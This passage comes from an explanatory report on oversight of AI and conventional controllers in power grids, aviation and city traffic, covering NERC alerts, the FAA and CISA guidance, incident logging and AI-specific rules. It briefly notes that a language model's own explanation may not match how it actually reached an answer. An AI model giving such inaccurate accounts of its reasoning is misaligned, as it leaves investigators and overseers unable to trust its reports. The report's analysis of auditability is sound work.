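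| Line owners | Set up a process for testing and verifying new sites |
| Planners and line owners | Change the network so that an ordinary short circuit doesn't make sites disconnect |
| Line owners | Record how sites behave during disturbances |
| Operators | Set up direct communication with sites, so that they can send instructions in an emergency |

The alert went to grid companies and planners. Companies had to acknowledge it and answer 33 questions by 3 August, but they face no penalty if they don't carry out the actions. NERC cannot yet give data centres duties of their own because they are not registered with it.

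That may change. Mark Henry, chief engineer at the body that oversees NERC's standards in Texas, reports in *Large Load Risk* (2026) that NERC must file its first standards for computational loads by the end of 2026 and a plan for further ones by 31 March 2027. A NERC working group is also preparing a request for a standard on how these loads behave in a disturbance. In a draft paper, the group recommends starting from a Texas rule that covers ride-through and how fast sites may return to the grid.

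The seven actions would work just as well for a fleet of learned controllers, because a planner needs to know how a device will respond to low voltage whether an engineer chose that response or training produced it. The third action would be especially useful, because a software update can change a controller's behaviour overnight without anyone touching the equipment.

### The FAA's roadmap and the guidance from CISA

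The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. Learned AI is easier to approve because engineers can test the same version that will fly. The FAA plans to begin with low-risk uses and build on its existing safety methods. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, since this can obscure the responsibility of the people who design and use it.

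The roadmap leaves open how much evidence a planning tool like SMART needs. The FAA is also in an awkward position with SMART because it bought the software, uses it and oversees its safety, although a separate office within the agency handles the oversight. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Authority is separate from NATS and could publish its own review of the 2023 failure.

In December 2025, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published the most direct advice for owners of control systems, with Australia's cyber security centre and partners in several other countries. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* tells owners to understand the risks of AI, check that they need it, set up governance and testing, and keep people and fail-safes in place. The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They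 also recommend sending data out of the control network to an AI system, rather than giving the system permanent access to that network.

The guidance is not binding. It could still influence contracts and insurance, and an owner who ignored it might have to explain why after an accident.

### Approving a product and approving a network

The AI Act and most equipment approvals cover one product at a time. But the data centres in Virginia and the collision avoidance equipment over Überlingen worked as designed, and the trouble came from how they interacted with other controllers. Responsibility for such interactions differs between power grids, air traffic and city traffic.

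| | Power grid | Air traffic | City streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who studies interactions? | Planners who model the whole network | Regulators and standards bodies | The city authority, if anyone |
| Who can order a disconnection or a halt? | Grid operators and regional coordinators | Air traffic and flow managers | The city for its signals, and licensing authorities for driverless fleets |
| Who investigates? | Grid companies, regulators and expert panels | Independent accident investigators | Police for crashes, but often nobody for gridlock |

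Testing every combination of controllers soon becomes impractical. If 12 suppliers have controllers in one region, there are 66 pairs to test. Each update affects 11 pairs, so monthly updates from every supplier would require 132 tests a month, without counting groups of three or more. With a shared limit, such as a maximum change in output per minute, each update needs only one test, though someone still has to check that the limit is safe when all the controllers reach it at once.

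Planners also need a way to test AI controllers, but real suppliers may want to keep their policies private, as the companies in the drone experiment did. Manufacturers of power electronics already give grid companies sealed simulation models, which show how a device responds without revealing its code. AI suppliers could do the same if they sent a new simulation model with every update.

Authority to disconnect is clearest on the grid, where operators can cut off customers to prevent a wider blackout. They have less control over what happens inside a data centre, so a 2025 Texas law requires large new loads to be able to cut their consumption in an emergency. San Francisco had no such arrangement for driverless cars during its power cut, and the mayor had to phone Waymo's chief executive. The AI Act lets national authorities order a supplier to correct or withdraw a product, but that procedure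 is suited to fixing a faulty model, not to stopping a disturbance that is already spreading.

Aviation has the best arrangement for finding out why something went wrong. Accident investigators are independent of the airline, the air navigation provider and the regulator, and they investigate to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. The AI Act instead requires the supplier to report a serious incident to the authorities and investigate it. The supplier knows its product best, but it has a stake in what the investigation finds and may not have access to the records of the other controllers involved.

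### What a record has to contain

In October 2026 an expert told Wilden that most power companies would be unable to trace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons after the fact. This was one unnamed person's judgement and not the result of a survey, so it doesn't show how many companies have the problem. It does describe the right test. To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs:

- the measurements the controller received, including any that were late, missing or wrong
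- the version of the model, its settings and, for a language model, its full instructions and tool calls
- the action it proposed and any alternatives it showed
- the verdict of the action check
- who approved the action, what that person could see and how long the review took
- the command that the machine carried out, and how the network responded

The records also need accurate times. During the Iberian blackout, plants in five provinces disconnected within about a second. If one company's clock is two seconds slow, an investigator could mistake an effect for its cause. The task force on the 2003 blackout in North America recommended synchronised recorders for this reason, and NERC's standard for them now requires their clocks to be within two milliseconds of universal time.

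Lack of storage space rarely stops operators from keeping records. A junction controller that reads 79 numbers every five seconds produces about 11 megabytes a day, or 4 gigabytes a year, at eight bytes per number. A thousand junctions would produce 4 terabytes a year, which fits on one hard disk. Camera footage takes far more space and raises privacy questions, so a city may prefer to keep only the vehicle counts. An investigator could then not tell whether the software had counted correctly.

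Recording why a controller acted is harder. If an ordinary neural network stays fixed after training, engineers can feed the recorded measurements into the same version and get the same answer. They can then change one measurement at a time to find out which ones mattered. With a language model, repeating the request may give a different answer, and the supplier may have withdrawn the version that was used. The model's own explanation is not a reliable substitute for these tests, because it may not match how the model reached its answer. The owner's contract should therefore guarantee access to old versions for as long as the owner keeps the logs.

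The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. Suppliers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suppliers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. International aviation rules already require air navigation providers to keep radio and surveillance recordings for at least 30 days. Six months is long enough to investigate an obvious blackout, but it may be too short for a fault that shows only once a year, such as a forecasting system that goes wrong in severe cold, because the previous winter's logs could be gone before anyone compares the two winters.

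New York is starting by finding out where its utilities use AI. The state's Public Service Commission gave electricity, gas and water companies 60 days from 17 September to list every use and disclose their procedures, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission will compare those procedures with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that companies will have to report twice a year.

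This relies on what companies declare about themselves, although headlines called it an audit. Companies may overlook an AI feature that a supplier has added in an update. The commission's definition is also broad, covering any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. It could include the ordinary solvers that grid companies have used for decades. Two companies with the same software might therefore submit very different lists. The commission could learn more by picking a few AI decisions at random and asking the company to reconstruct each one within a day.

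### Whether AI needs rules of its own

Some people want AI-specific rules that require human approval for important decisions. Others think a network needs performance standards that apply to every controller, regardless of the technology it uses.

One argument for special rules is that a standard is useful only if someone can show that a controller meets it. This is harder for a neural network than for a relay with readable settings, especially when the failures in question are very rare. The European Union justifies its rules by citing risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour, weak robustness and a lack of transparency. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, goes further in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, calling systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace how they reach decisions and rejecting the idea that the label "AI" justifies less control.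 Sharma and Pursiainen argue for human approval because AI may behave unpredictably in a crisis unlike anything in its training, while people can reconsider what kind of problem they are facing.

Supporters of general standards can point out that conventional devices caused the German 50.2 Hz problem and the disconnections in Virginia, so a rule for AI alone would have prevented neither. A data centre that disconnects at the wrong moment does the same harm whether software learned the setting or an engineer typed it in. Separate rules for AI also give suppliers a reason to argue about what counts as AI, and can impose two sets of paperwork on one machine. The EU accepted part of this argument in July 2026, when it moved AI in machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements and into the machinery rules, partly to avoid overlap.

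General standards are better when a test can show whether a device complies. For example, a laboratory can lower the voltage for a tenth of a second and check whether a device stays connected, without knowing how the device works. But a standard can itself create a common cause of failure if every device follows it in the same way, as Germany's solar installations did, so regulators have to simulate what happens when all the devices comply at once.

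Such a test is not available for a controller that has to choose well among thousands of network configurations. In that case, the supplier should have to provide more evidence for a learned controller than for a written rule, including the conditions it was trained on, the versions in service and the logs. The performance standard would still apply.

Mandatory approval is harder to defend as a general rule, because it protects the network only where operators have time to review each decision. A regulator could let owners count approval as a safeguard only if they show that operators would get, say, three uninterrupted minutes for each decision, even in a severe disturbance.
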